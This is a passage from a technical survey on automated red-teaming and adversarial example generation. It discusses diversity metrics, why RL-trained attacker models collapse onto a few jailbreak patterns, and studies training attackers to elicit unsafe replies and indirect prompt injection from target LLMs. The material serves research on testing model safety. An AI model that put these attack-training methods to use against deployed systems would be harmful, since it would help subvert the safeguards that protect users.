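where $\rho_k(i)$ is that distance, $d$ is the number of dimensions and $C$ depends only on $N$, $k$ and $d$. The estimates are unreliable in high dimensions, so the team first compresses the embeddings, and recommends 8 to 12 dimensions. Larger datasets also scored lower simply because their points were closer together. The team therefore compares random samples of equal size. The results are only good for ranking datasets, since this kind of entropy has no natural zero.

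Garg and colleagues then had the generator write three variants of each problem and kept the two least similar to the problems it already had. This raised diversity on the sets grown from MBPP, but it also made the problems easier for o4-mini, whose success rate rose from 70% to 77%. On a version where the generator wrote only harder variants, the success rate rose from 63% to 72%. Their explanation is that the generator has trouble writing difficult problems that are very different from its seed problems.

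### Which examples to count

All of these measures are misleading if the set contains random strings of words or failed attacks, since both are extremely varied. Human ratings don't fully solve this, because people tend to confuse variety with quality, as *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) notes.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, asked language models for open-ended programs and counted only those that ran without errors. Two programs were the same if they gave the same outputs on every test input. Their score is the number of different valid programs divided by the number of attempts. By embedding distance, a base model, which has had no training to follow instructions, looked the most diverse, though very few of its programs ran. On the score that counts validity, models trained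 on human preferences did better. For adversarial examples, the equivalent is

$$\frac{\text{different failure modes among valid, successful examples}}{\text{attempts}}.$$

They also propose a version based on pairs, but it treats a working program and a broken one as different. Fifty copies of one working program plus fifty broken ones would therefore score 0.51, compared with 0.01 under the simple count. Their variant for ordinary text avoids this flaw by crediting a pair only if both members are valid.

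A tester can also measure diversity twice, once over all attempts and once over the successful ones. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) computes embedding distance over all of a model's answers and again over the correct ones, and treats the difference as variety that comes from errors. The set of successful attempts will be smaller, which lowers any count of distinct kinds, so comparisons between generators need equal numbers of successes as well as attempts.

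Even among valid successes, each measure has its own blind spots:

| Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Mean embedding distance | Changing the topic around one idiom raises it; so does copying two unrelated texts |
| Self-BLEU and chrF | Rewording one example looks like variety; long texts look repetitive |
| Number of topics or error types | A kind that occurs once counts fully; larger sets contain more kinds |
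| Share of cells filled | One mislabelled example fills a cell; kinds missing from the grid never count |
| Effective number of modes | Splitting one mode into several raises it; small samples miss rare modes |
| Embedding entropy | Nonsense raises it; larger sets score lower |

Labelling errors can greatly inflate measured coverage. If a thousand successes all belong to one cell and the labelling model mislabels 5% of them, those fifty examples could make dozens of empty cells count as filled.

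Measures of the texts and of the failures can also disagree, as they did for MT-breaker's seedless texts.

### R-Diverse and the illusion of variety

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied a generator that scored well on its own diversity measure but produced repetitive questions. One language model, the Challenger, writes maths questions, and another, the Solver, trains on them, in alternating rounds. The Challenger is rewarded most when about half of the Solver's answers to a question agree, a sign that the question is difficult but within the Solver's reach. R-Zero, an earlier system of this kind, also penalized questions that resembled others in the same batch, measured by BLEU. The penalty fell during training, but the questions became more repetitive.

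Li and colleagues give two reasons. In the *local diversity illusion*, each batch is varied but the Challenger repeats questions from earlier rounds, which the penalty doesn't cover. In the *surface diversity illusion*, the questions differ in wording but need the same reasoning. For example, one question is how many ways there are to paint ten houses in three colours so that no neighbours match, and another is the same problem with a mayor, twenty houses and ten colours.

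Their alternative compares the skills that the questions exercise. A code-writing model turns each question $q$ into a short program that solves it, with generic names like $x$ in place of "apples". An embedding model turns the program into a vector $\phi(q)$. Repetition within a round is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of these vectors. Repetition across rounds compares the new questions $Q$ with a memory $M$ of old ones:

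$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\Bigl(\tfrac12\max_{e\in M}\cos(\phi(q),e)+\tfrac12\,\underset{e\in M}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(\phi(q),e)\Bigr).$$

R-Diverse penalizes the Challenger using both the maximum and the mean similarity of a new question to old ones. The maximum detects a near-copy of a single old question, and the mean detects a gradual return to the kinds of questions already asked.

As a check, GPT-4o compared new questions with the three most similar old ones. The share it labeled as duplicates rose from 71% to 84% over training under R-Zero, but fell from 59% to 53% under R-Diverse. These shares are high partly because GPT-4o was instructed to label a question as a duplicate when in doubt. The comparison may also favor R-Diverse, because the three old questions were retrieved using the same embeddings that its Challenger had trained against.

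The Solver's test scores are better evidence. A Solver with 4 billion parameters started with an average of 42.6 on seven maths tests. R-Zero raised the average to 49.1 after three rounds, but it fell to 42.9 by the fifth. R-Diverse raised it to 52.6. Removing the skill-based measure from R-Diverse reduced that score to 50.5, and removing the memory penalty and replay of old questions instead reduced it to 49.6.

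R-Diverse also shows why difficulty needs to be measured against a fixed reference. In each round, the current Solver got about half the questions right, by design. The Solver from the first round got 55% of the first round's questions right but only 41% of the fifth's. The questions had become harder, which the current Solver's failure rate would not have revealed.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method only works on tasks that a program can solve. No program captures why a system translates an idiom word for word, so testers in areas like translation still have to label the causes of failures some other way.

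### An early attempt to score both at once

Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, required each example to be both difficult and new. Their target was a classifier that detects toxic comments. They took a dataset with five kinds of toxicity, set one kind aside, and gave each generator 25 comments from the other four. An example counted fully only if the classifier missed it *and* it belonged to the kind they had set aside. These are the results when that kind was attacks on people's identity:

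| Method | Fooled the classifier | New kind | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing words with synonyms | 6.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewriting by a small language model | 43.6% | 7.4% | 2.8% |
| Rewriting by a large model after explaining the toxicity | 57.2% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Naming a new kind of toxicity, then adapting the comment to it | 21.6% | 26.0% | 5.0% |

The method that fooled the classifier most often never did so with a new kind of comment. No method's joint score exceeded 6% for any of the five kinds of comment.

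Separate scores for difficulty and diversity would have made the methods look better than the joint rate does. If fooling the classifier and being of the new kind were unrelated, the joint rate would be about the product of the two separate rates. It was lower than that in all fifteen combinations of method and kind in the main results. For obscene comments, the small language model fooled the classifier 47.8% of the time and produced the new kind 13.8% of the time. The product of these rates is 6.6%, but the joint rate was 0.8%. So the new kinds were easier for the classifier to catch, at least in these samples of fifty.

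The methods are old now, and the figures are rough because a language model classified the comments with only 76% to 86% accuracy. Comments of the new kind were so rare that many of those it found could be labelling errors.

### What to report

For difficulty:

- The number of attempts, the number of successes, and what counts as one attempt. Kaur cites a model card that reports 4 failures in 328 prompts but sampled five answers to each, so nobody can recover the failure rate per answer.
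- ASR@1 and ASR@k with the value of $k$, and the success rate for each goal.
- Results on the target and on models that the generator never queried.
- The judge's error rates on a hand-checked sample, separately for each target and method.
- The share of invalid examples. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) scores invalid outputs as zero for quality, so that they pull down the average instead of disappearing from it.

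For diversity:

- One measure of the texts and one of the failures, both over valid successes, with the same number of examples for every method.
- The effective number of failure modes and the share of the largest one, with the rule for telling modes apart.
- The embedding model, or the list of kinds and the accuracy of whoever assigned them.
- Repetition of examples from earlier rounds, if the generator ran more than once.
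- The joint rate: how many attempts produced a valid failure of a new kind.

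## Why a search for failures narrows to a few of them

Training a generator only for difficulty gives it no credit for variety. Mathematically, this reward favours a few patterns, and two experiments from November 2026 tracked the narrowing round by round.

### What the objective asks for

Suppose a generator writes text $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$ and earns reward $r(y)$ for it. The expected reward is

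$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y).$$

This is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the highest single reward, and a generator that always writes the text with the highest reward reaches that maximum. Moving some probability to other texts lowers the average, or leaves it unchanged if they earn the same reward. If a hundred idioms all defeat the translation system completely, a generator that uses all hundred gets the same score as one that writes only "ring a bell".

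A KL penalty changes the best solution. The generator now maximizes $J(\pi)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. To find the optimum, define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

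$$\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the generator. The second is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. For any two texts $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}.$$

Suppose the starting model writes $a$ and $b$ equally often, and the judge scores them 0.8 and 0.7. The trained generator writes $a$ only 1.1 times as often as $b$ at $\beta=1$, but 22,000 times as often at $\beta=0.01$. At the lower value, a consistent bias of 0.1 in the judge's scores would be enough to remove $b$ from the test set.

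*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that the penalty prevents collapse, because every text the starting model could write keeps a probability above zero. The probabilities do stay above zero, but a text with odds of 1 to 22,000 will probably not appear in a set of a thousand. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) draw the opposite conclusion in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They argue that with a weak penalty, a narrow output is the correct solution to the problem the trainer posed, so a better training algorithm would only reach it more reliably.

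Ties cause a different problem. If $a$ and $b$ earn the same reward, the exponential equals one and their odds stay the same as in the starting model. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that weakening the penalty does not change those odds. Ties are common in safety testing, where the judge often gives one point for a success and zero for anything else. An attack that the starting model writes a hundred times less often than another stays a hundred times rarer, even if both always work.

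By this formula, yes-or-no rewards should at least preserve the variety among the starting model's successes. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why training can still lose it. The ideal generator would produce only the successful texts, in their original proportions, but a real network can't represent that distribution exactly. Among the imperfect generators it can represent, when the penalty is weak, one with a slightly higher success rate scores better during training, however narrow its output.

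For example, suppose one generator writes only a varied set of texts that makes up 5% of the starting model's output, and succeeds 95% of the time. Its KL divergence from the starting model is $\ln 20$, or about 3. A second generator succeeds 97% of the time by repeating a single text that the starting model writes once in 22,000 tries, which gives a divergence of about 10. The varied generator scores $0.95-3\beta$ and the repetitive one $0.97-10\beta$, so the repetitive one scores higher when $\beta$ is below about 0.003.

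Some trainers swap the two distributions in the penalty and use $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which heavily penalizes the generator for dropping anything the starting model writes. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a limit on how much this helps. If the best strategy beats every other by at least $\Delta$ in reward, and the starting model uses it with probability $\nu$, the other strategies keep a combined share of at most $\beta(1-\nu)/\Delta$. With $\beta=0.01$, $\Delta=0.1$ and $\nu=0.07$, that is 9.3%, compared with at most 0.06% under the usual penalty. The swap therefore helps, but the generator still collapses if the penalty is weak enough.

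### How a small advantage compounds

Training would reach the optimum if it ran for long enough. A toy calculation shows how quickly a generator can get close.

Suppose 7% of a generator's examples use a certain pattern. These succeed 62% of the time, and the rest succeed 52% of the time. After each round, the generator's new shares are its old shares weighted by success. If $p_t$ is the pattern's share after $t$ rounds,

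$$p_{t+1}=\frac{0.62\,p_t}{0.62\,p_t+0.52\,(1-p_t)}.$$

Each round multiplies the pattern's odds by $62/52$, or about 1.19. Its share grows from 8% after one round to 38% after twelve, passes half in the fifteenth, and reaches 84% after 24. Meanwhile, the overall success rate rises only from 53% to 60%, so the generator loses most of its variety while gaining less than 8 points of difficulty.

This illustration assumes that success rates stay constant and that the generator copies its successes in exact proportion. Neither is true in real training. Under these assumptions, each pattern's share after $T$ rounds is proportional to its starting share times $s^T$, where $s$ is its success rate. Since $s^T=e^{T\ln s}$, these shares are the KL optimum for a reward of $\ln s$ and a penalty weight of $1/T$, so running more rounds has the same effect as weakening the penalty.

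The speed of narrowing depends on the ratio of the success rates rather than the gap between them. If the rates were 20% and 10%, also ten points apart, the pattern's share would grow from 7% to more than half in four rounds. A search against a target that rarely fails could therefore narrow faster than a search against one that fails often.

### The group-relative update

The recent experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Older methods train a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO compares each example with others written for the same goal instead, which, as Lambert explains, saves the memory that the second network would need. One update for a safety attacker goes like this:

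1. The generator writes a group of attacks for one goal, for example 16.
2. The target answers each attack, and the judge gives it a reward $r_i$ of 1 for a success or 0 for a failure.
3. Each attack gets an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation: $A_i=(r_i-\bar r)/\sigma_r$.
4. The update makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in attacks with a positive advantage more likely, and every token in attacks with a negative advantage less likely.
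5. A clipping rule limits each change. If $\rho$ is a token's new probability divided by its old one, the update maximizes $\min(\rho A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,0.8,1.2)\,A_i)$, so raising a successful token's probability by more than 20% earns nothing extra.
6. A KL penalty pulls the generator back towards the starting model.

If 4 of the 16 attacks succeed, each success has an advantage of $+1.73$ and each failure has $-0.58$. If only one succeeds, its advantage is $+3.87$. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from the group.

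None of these steps compares one success with another. If three of the four successes open in the same way and the fourth opens differently, all four get the same advantage, so the shared opening is reinforced three times and the other only once. Common patterns therefore receive more of the total reinforcement simply because they are common.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive this effect for a generator that picks from a fixed list of outcomes. If $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ is its reward minus the average, gradient training changes the odds at the rate

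$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j.$$

Suppose two outcomes with probabilities of 60% and 30% both earn a reward of 1, and the remaining 10% of attempts earn 0. The average reward is 0.9, so both good outcomes have an advantage of 0.1. The push on each outcome is its probability times its advantage, which is 0.06 for the more common one and 0.03 for the other, so the gap between their probabilities widens even though they earn the same reward.

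Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable under expected reward, whatever exploration bonus or KL penalty the trainer adds. That seems too strong. If every outcome earns the same, all the advantages are zero and nothing moves. A KL penalty also changes the objective, and at its optimum equally good outcomes keep their starting odds. Still, the effect appears in practice. On a grid with four equally good regions, a generator trained with GRPO put most of its probability on one of them, even with a bonus for randomness. (Their remedy is to divide each reward by how often the outcome occurs, so that the generator samples outcomes in proportion to their reward.)

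### Early reports of collapse

Perez and colleagues expected this problem in 2022, and added a KL penalty to keep their generator from settling on a single high-reward question. They gave the penalty a weight of $\alpha$ and the reward a weight of $1-\alpha$, and tried $\alpha$ at 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4. The reward was $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the judge's probability that the reply was offensive. This grows without limit as the judge becomes more certain, and going from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 2.3 points. By the formula for the optimum, those 2.3 points would multiply a question's odds by about 215 at $\alpha=0.3$ and by about 32 at $\alpha=0.4$. (These are rough figures, because the penalty worked word by word and training may not have reached the optimum.)

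The small change in $\alpha$ made a large difference. At 0.3, the generator kept returning to the question about being invisible. At 0.4, its questions were about as difficult and varied as those that paid human adversaries wrote for an earlier dataset.

Perez and colleagues also trained the generator to imitate questions that had worked. The questions it then produced were about as difficult as those from few-shot prompting but less varied, even though the researchers trained it for only one pass through the data to protect diversity. So a generator's questions can become less varied without reinforcement learning, as long as it is trained on its successes.

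In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model, GPT-2-large, to write prompts that would make a larger one, GPT-2-xl, produce toxic text. The reward combined a classifier's harmfulness score with a diversity term, which measured how far apart the prompts in a batch were. With both terms, an average of 31% of GPT-2-xl's outputs were toxic, up from under 1% without the prompts. When they removed the diversity term, GPT-2-large wrote prompts made almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of the outputs were toxic.

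That collapse didn't produce harder examples, so it doesn't illustrate the trade-off. The generator may have found text that fooled the classifier used to train it, or training may have broken down. In a second experiment, which tried to get false statements from GPT-3, the generator wrote exactly the same prompt in 61 of 100 samples when trained without the diversity term. Casper and colleagues still saw some collapse with the term included.

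### Three runs that narrowed

These early systems used weaker models and older algorithms, but the co-training system in *Learning to Attack and Defend* showed the same narrowing with GRPO. This result prompted Tava, a researcher at Microsoft, to study the narrowing more closely.

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B to generate attacks against Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. In each iteration, the generator wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful goals, and Tava updated it using GRPO, with attack success as the only reward. After every second iteration, Tava trained Phi-4-mini to refuse some of the attacks that had worked. The experiment had three runs of 24 iterations, each with a different random seed.

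To measure diversity, Tava had the generator write eight attacks for each of 26 other goals. The diversity score is the mean embedding distance between attacks on the same goal, divided by the same distance for the untrained generator. A score of 1 means no change, and 0.75 means the mean distance fell by a quarter.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity after 24 iterations | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
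| Diversity, matched for length | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| ASR@1, before and after | 4% → 73% | 0% → 58% | 0% → 81% |
| ASR@8, before and after | 15% → 100% | 23% → 100% | 19% → 100% |
| Near-duplicates, before and after | 4.5% → 21.2% | 3.0% → 19.2% | 0% → 13.0% |

Diversity rose to 1.41 in one run and 1.66 in another before falling below its starting level. Tava ended the runs partly for budget reasons, but did so after seeing that diversity had dropped, so the confidence intervals around the final values somewhat understate the uncertainty.

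Part of the fall occurred because the attacks grew longer, by between 16% and 107%, and longer texts tend to have embeddings that are closer together. Comparing only attacks of similar length raised the final figures by about 0.07 to 0.09, so most of the decline remained. The correction is rough, because in two of the runs nearly all the late attacks were in the longest of three length bands.

An automatic labeller sorted the successful attacks into broad families. One family, which presents the request as fiction or a hypothetical, grew from 14% of successes in the first three iterations to 63% in the last three. In run 1, a single family had 79% of successes. Run 3 lost about as much embedding diversity, even though its successes ended up spread over four families with 17% to 32% each, so attacks within a family must also have become more alike. A tester who only counted families would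 have missed most of the narrowing in run 3.

### Testing six possible causes

The three runs show that the search narrowed, but not why. The follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), compared three versions of the training, with one run of each. One repeated the original setup, one kept the target frozen, and one halved the generator's learning rate while still updating the target.

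| | Original | Frozen target | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity at iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Diversity at iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Same, adjusted for length | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| ASR at iteration 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| ASR at iteration 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |

(The ASR is the share of all attacks on the 26 test goals that succeeded against the untrained target.)

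Tava used these runs, and the records of the three earlier ones, to check six possible causes:

| Possible cause | Check | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The target learns to refuse, so fewer attacks work | Freeze the target | Diversity still fell, and sooner |
| Some patterns work better from the start | Compare attacks that resemble earlier successes with the rest | They succeeded 10 to 15 points more often |
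| The reward reinforces whatever succeeds | Compare successes with all attacks | Successes were less varied from the first iteration |
| Each update uses at most 512 attacks | Compare those attacks with all the usable ones | They were equally varied |
| A few very large updates do the damage | Halve the learning rate | Diversity fell later and by less, but still fell |
| The diversity measure is misleading | Adjust for length | This explained part of the fall |

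Tava concludes that the narrowing probably arises in the step from the judge's score to the generator's next attacks. Some patterns succeed more often than others, and rewarding only success makes them more common, much as in the toy calculation. In all 72 updates of the earlier runs, the successful attacks were closer together than the full set of attacks. In the new runs, the distance between successes was 70% to 93% of the distance between all attacks. Attacks that resembled earlier successes had an advantage of about 13 or 14 points in all three versions over iterations 2 to 12, so updating the target made little difference to that advantage.

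Tava also tracked the most common four-word opening. In the original setup, 7% to 16% of attacks used it in iterations 7 to 11, and 83% to 88% did in the last four. Late in that run, attacks with the opening succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%, the same rates as in the toy calculation. The final share is close to the toy's 84% partly by luck, because the real takeover took about fourteen iterations, not 24. Earlier in the run, the success rates were 35% with the opening and 21% without it. At those rates, the toy pattern would make up more than half of attacks within six rounds.

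Over iterations 9 to 14, attacks with the opening had a positive average advantage. By iteration 17 most attacks used the opening, so their average advantage was near zero, and attacks without it had a clearly negative one. At that stage, training was mainly making those other attacks less likely, even though about half of them still worked.

### Whether slower training or a moving target helps

At iteration 12, halving the learning rate appears to have preserved nearly all the diversity, but only 16% of that generator's attacks were succeeding, compared with 50% in the original setup. Tava therefore also compared the runs at similar success rates. When 40% to 50% of attacks succeeded, average diversity was 0.93 in the original setup, 0.75 with half the learning rate and 0.68 with the frozen target. In this comparison, slower training produced less diversity than the original setup, though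 each average covers only one to four iterations.

Tava estimates that updating the target delays the narrowing by about six iterations, because diversity first fell below 0.75 at iteration 16 in the original setup and at iteration 10 with the frozen target. But the three runs in the earlier study also updated the target, and their diversity first fell below 0.75 at iterations 12, 10 and 11. The run that took 16 iterations was unusually slow, so the true delay could be much shorter.

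Some other evidence suggests that updating the target delays the narrowing. The four runs with an updated target had an average diversity of 0.76 at iteration 12, well above the frozen run's 0.496. But the frozen run also made two very large updates before the target's first update could have had any effect, and these may have made it narrow sooner. By iteration 24, the frozen and original runs had nearly the same diversity. The target's updates were small, at about 12 training steps each, so training the target more heavily might have a different effect.

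Success rose before diversity fell, which suggests stopping early. At iteration 8 of the original setup, the generator succeeded at least once in eight attempts on 92% of the goals, and its diversity was 1.105, higher than at the start. After eight iterations, one of the three earlier runs had a diversity of 1.08, but the other two had already fallen to 0.84 and 0.79, and one of those two had an ASR@1 of only 4%. Stopping early may work if the tester measures diversity during training, but a fixed stopping point would be unreliable.

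### How far to trust these results

Each version in the follow-up had only one run, and runs vary a lot. The original and frozen versions had identical settings for the first two iterations, yet their diversity already differed by 0.16. Tava decided in advance to make the main comparisons at iteration 12. Results from later iterations are exploratory, as are the comparisons at equal success and the analysis of openings.

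A single classifier judged every attack, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. If it wrongly marked one style of attack as successful, the generator would converge on that style, and the target's apparent weakness would actually be the classifier's error.

The diversity figures also depend on a single embedding model. A measure of shared three-word sequences stayed between 0.98 and 1.04 times its initial value during training, because attacks on the same goal shared few such sequences from the start. The length adjustment is unstable too. For the original setup at iteration 24, the adjusted figure was 0.68 on one set of attacks and 0.54 on a fresh set from the same generator.

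The evidence that reward causes repetition is indirect, because Tava didn't change the reward or measure whether each update made particular attacks more likely. If success drives the mix of attacks, a family that is over-represented among the successes in one iteration should grow in the next. The correlation between over-representation and growth was close to zero in the three earlier runs (0.15, 0.09 and −0.01) and higher in the follow-up (0.30 to 0.65). The broad families may be too coarse to show the effect, since attacks also converged within them. The explanation fits the mathematics and most of the records, but a decisive test would need to reward variety and check whether diversity recovers at the same success rate.

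### Why prompting alone also repeats

A generator that never trains on its successes can still be repetitive. Each call to a language model with the same prompt draws from the same probabilities, with no record of what the other calls produced. If the model has a 5% chance of choosing a certain idea, that idea will appear in about 50 of every thousand examples. Earlier training may also have made the probabilities lopsided. Sinha and colleagues cite several studies in which training on human preferences reduced the variety of a model's answers.

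*LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured this by prompting GPT-4o mini, an older model, to write test questions from a description of the task. The paper compared these questions with human-written benchmarks in mathematics, language understanding and common sense. The generated questions had a less varied vocabulary in all three subjects. Their embeddings were also closer together in mathematics and language understanding, but not in common sense.

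Yuan and colleagues recorded which of 21 models answered each question correctly, and counted how often these records differed between questions. By this measure, the generated questions were as varied as the human ones in mathematics and more varied in the other two subjects. Wrong answer keys may have inflated the result, since a wrong key marks correct answers as failures. The keys for the generated maths questions scored only 0.69 for correctness, on a scale where the human benchmark scores 1.

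Putting earlier successes into the prompt can narrow the search further, depending on where those successes come from. For few-shot prompting, Perez and colleagues chose example questions with probability proportional to $e^{r/T}$, where $r$ is the judge's probability that the reply was offensive and $T=0.1$. This is the same exponential weighting as in the KL optimum, and it makes a question rated 0.9 about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one rated 0.1. Even so, the new questions were about as varied as the zero-shot ones. Each prompt used a fresh draw of five examples from a fixed pool of half a million questions, so a successful pattern in the new questions could not become more common in later prompts.

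Yuan and colleagues fed the generator its own hardest questions and asked for harder ones. They expected this to make the questions more alike, so they had the generator write five candidates each time and kept the one whose vocabulary differed most from the examples in the prompt. With this selection rule, the feedback raised the error rate on the hardest maths questions from 43% to 60% without reducing measured diversity.

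## Giving each example its own seed or goal

The simplest safeguard for diversity is a list of what each example must start from or aim at. The tester writes the list in advance, and the generator works through the entries one by one. If the entries are varied, the examples should be too.

Information theory shows how much a list can guarantee. Let $S$ be the seed and $X$ the finished example. The entropy of the examples splits into two parts:

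$$H(X) = I(X;S) + H(X\mid S).$$

The first part measures how much an example reveals about its seed, and the second measures the variety among examples written from the same seed. If there are a thousand equally common seeds and a reader can always tell which one an example came from, the first part is $\ln 1000$. The effective number of different texts is then at least a thousand, even if the generator adds no variety of its own. This guarantee no longer holds if the generator strays so far from the seed that nobody can recognize it. It also doesn't guarantee a variety of failure modes, since the same idiom can appear in a thousand different news stories.

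### What to fix, and how tightly

An existing text is the most restrictive kind of seed because it gives the generator both a subject and wording to start from. In MT-breaker, these seeds kept the examples as varied as real texts but reduced difficulty by 20.6 points. A topic leaves the wording open, so the difficulty depends heavily on which topics are listed. A goal describes what the target should do wrong and leaves the approach open too, but using one requires a judge that can tell whether the target did that particular thing.

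A tester who starts from existing texts also has to decide how much of each text the generator may change. Kalikman and colleagues compared two versions of their word-swapping search on 200 English texts. The first could replace only whole words, and usually replaced one to three. The second could change any token, and another stage repaired the fluency afterward. In the table, xCOMET is an automatic quality score from 0 to 1, and people gave the other ratings, from 1 to 5, on a smaller sample.

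| Method | xCOMET | Translation quality, human | Grammar | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 0.93 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Paraphrasing model | 0.88 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Language model told to replace two words | 0.86 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Search, whole words only | 0.86 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Search, any token | 0.82 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

More freedom made the texts harder to translate and less like anything a person would write. It can also erase the seed, as when "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" became "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today." Seeds add very little variety to a set of rewrites like this one, so any variety must come mostly from the search.

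### Goals with their own grading rules

Safety researchers had mostly trained attackers against one general classifier of harmful replies, which gives the same reward for the thousandth copy of an attack as for the first. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) instead had a language model write many goals, then trained an attacker to achieve them.

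Each goal pairs an instruction, such as getting the target to recommend daily exercise to a user who asked about something else, with a criterion for the judge, in this case "urges daily exercise". The team at OpenAI used a single prompt to ask a language model for 200 such pairs. They also had a language model turn an existing dataset of human-written unsafe requests into goals and criteria. Varied goals are much easier to get from a language model than working attacks, and the goals only have to be varied.

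Training then runs as follows:

1. The attacker receives a goal and a plain example request for it, which almost never works.
2. It writes an attack, and the target answers.
3. A language model judges whether the answer meets the goal's criterion. Its probability of "yes" is the success reward.
4. The attacker learns whether it succeeded and has to write a different attack for the same goal. Each goal gets five attempts.

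The total reward for an attempt is a product:

$$R = R_{\text{success}} \times R_{\text{example}} \times R_{\text{different}} \times R_{\text{length}}.$$

Because the terms multiply, an attacker can't make up for a very low score on one of them by doing well on the rest.

$R_{\text{example}}$ applies only to the first attempt and keeps it close to the example request. It passes their cosine similarity through an S-shaped curve centred on 0.75, so a similarity of 0.9 earns about 0.82 and a similarity of 0.5 earns only 0.08. Since the example requests differ from each other, attacks that stay near them should differ too. $R_{\text{different}}$ applies from the second attempt onwards. If $\phi(p_t)$ is the embedding of attempt $t$, it is a rescaled version of

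$$1-\max_{t<T}\cos\bigl(\phi(p_t),\phi(p_T)\bigr),$$

so the attacker earns little for a near-copy of any earlier attempt. $R_{\text{length}}$ can halve the reward of a long attack. Beutel and colleagues added it because the attacker could otherwise raise its diversity score by padding attacks with arbitrary text.

The list of goals already supplies variety of subject, so one version of the method rewards only differences in style or tactics. It finds the directions in embedding space that the goals of a batch span, and subtracts the part of each attack's embedding that lies along them. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions, the remainder is

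$$\phi_{\text{style}}(p)=\phi(p)-QQ^{\top}\phi(p).$$

The attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5 and the target was GPT-4 Turbo, both long outdated. One task was to get unsafe replies from the target, with 5,000 training goals and 654 test goals. The other was indirect prompt injection, in which instructions planted in a web page or a tool's output make a model do something its user didn't ask for. It had 4,664 training goals and 1,102 test goals. Every method made ten attempts at each test goal, and the figures for trained attackers are averages over three training runs.

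| Method | Unsafe replies: ASR | Diversity | Style diversity | Injection: ASR | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 | 2% | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Training for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 | – | – | – |
| Training with a general novelty reward | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 | – | – | – |
| Goals and example similarity | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 | 32% | 0.21 | 0.56 |
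| The same, with repeated attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 | 42% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| The same, rewarding style differences | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 | 35% | 0.20 | 0.62 |

(The gaps are there because two of the methods need a general classifier. None exists for injection, where a reply can be right for one user's request and wrong for another's.)

On unsafe replies, goals and examples raised diversity from 0.02 to 0.11 and lowered the success rate by 7 points. Repeated attempts raised diversity by another 0.04 and lowered success by 3 more points. That is a good trade-off, although even the most diverse of these attackers scored well below the 0.24 achieved by prompting alone. The case for repeated attempts is weaker on injection, where diversity rose over the ten attempts but was no higher on average than for the attacker without this training. Results also varied a lot between runs. For example, the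 success rate under the novelty reward has a reported uncertainty of ±42 points.

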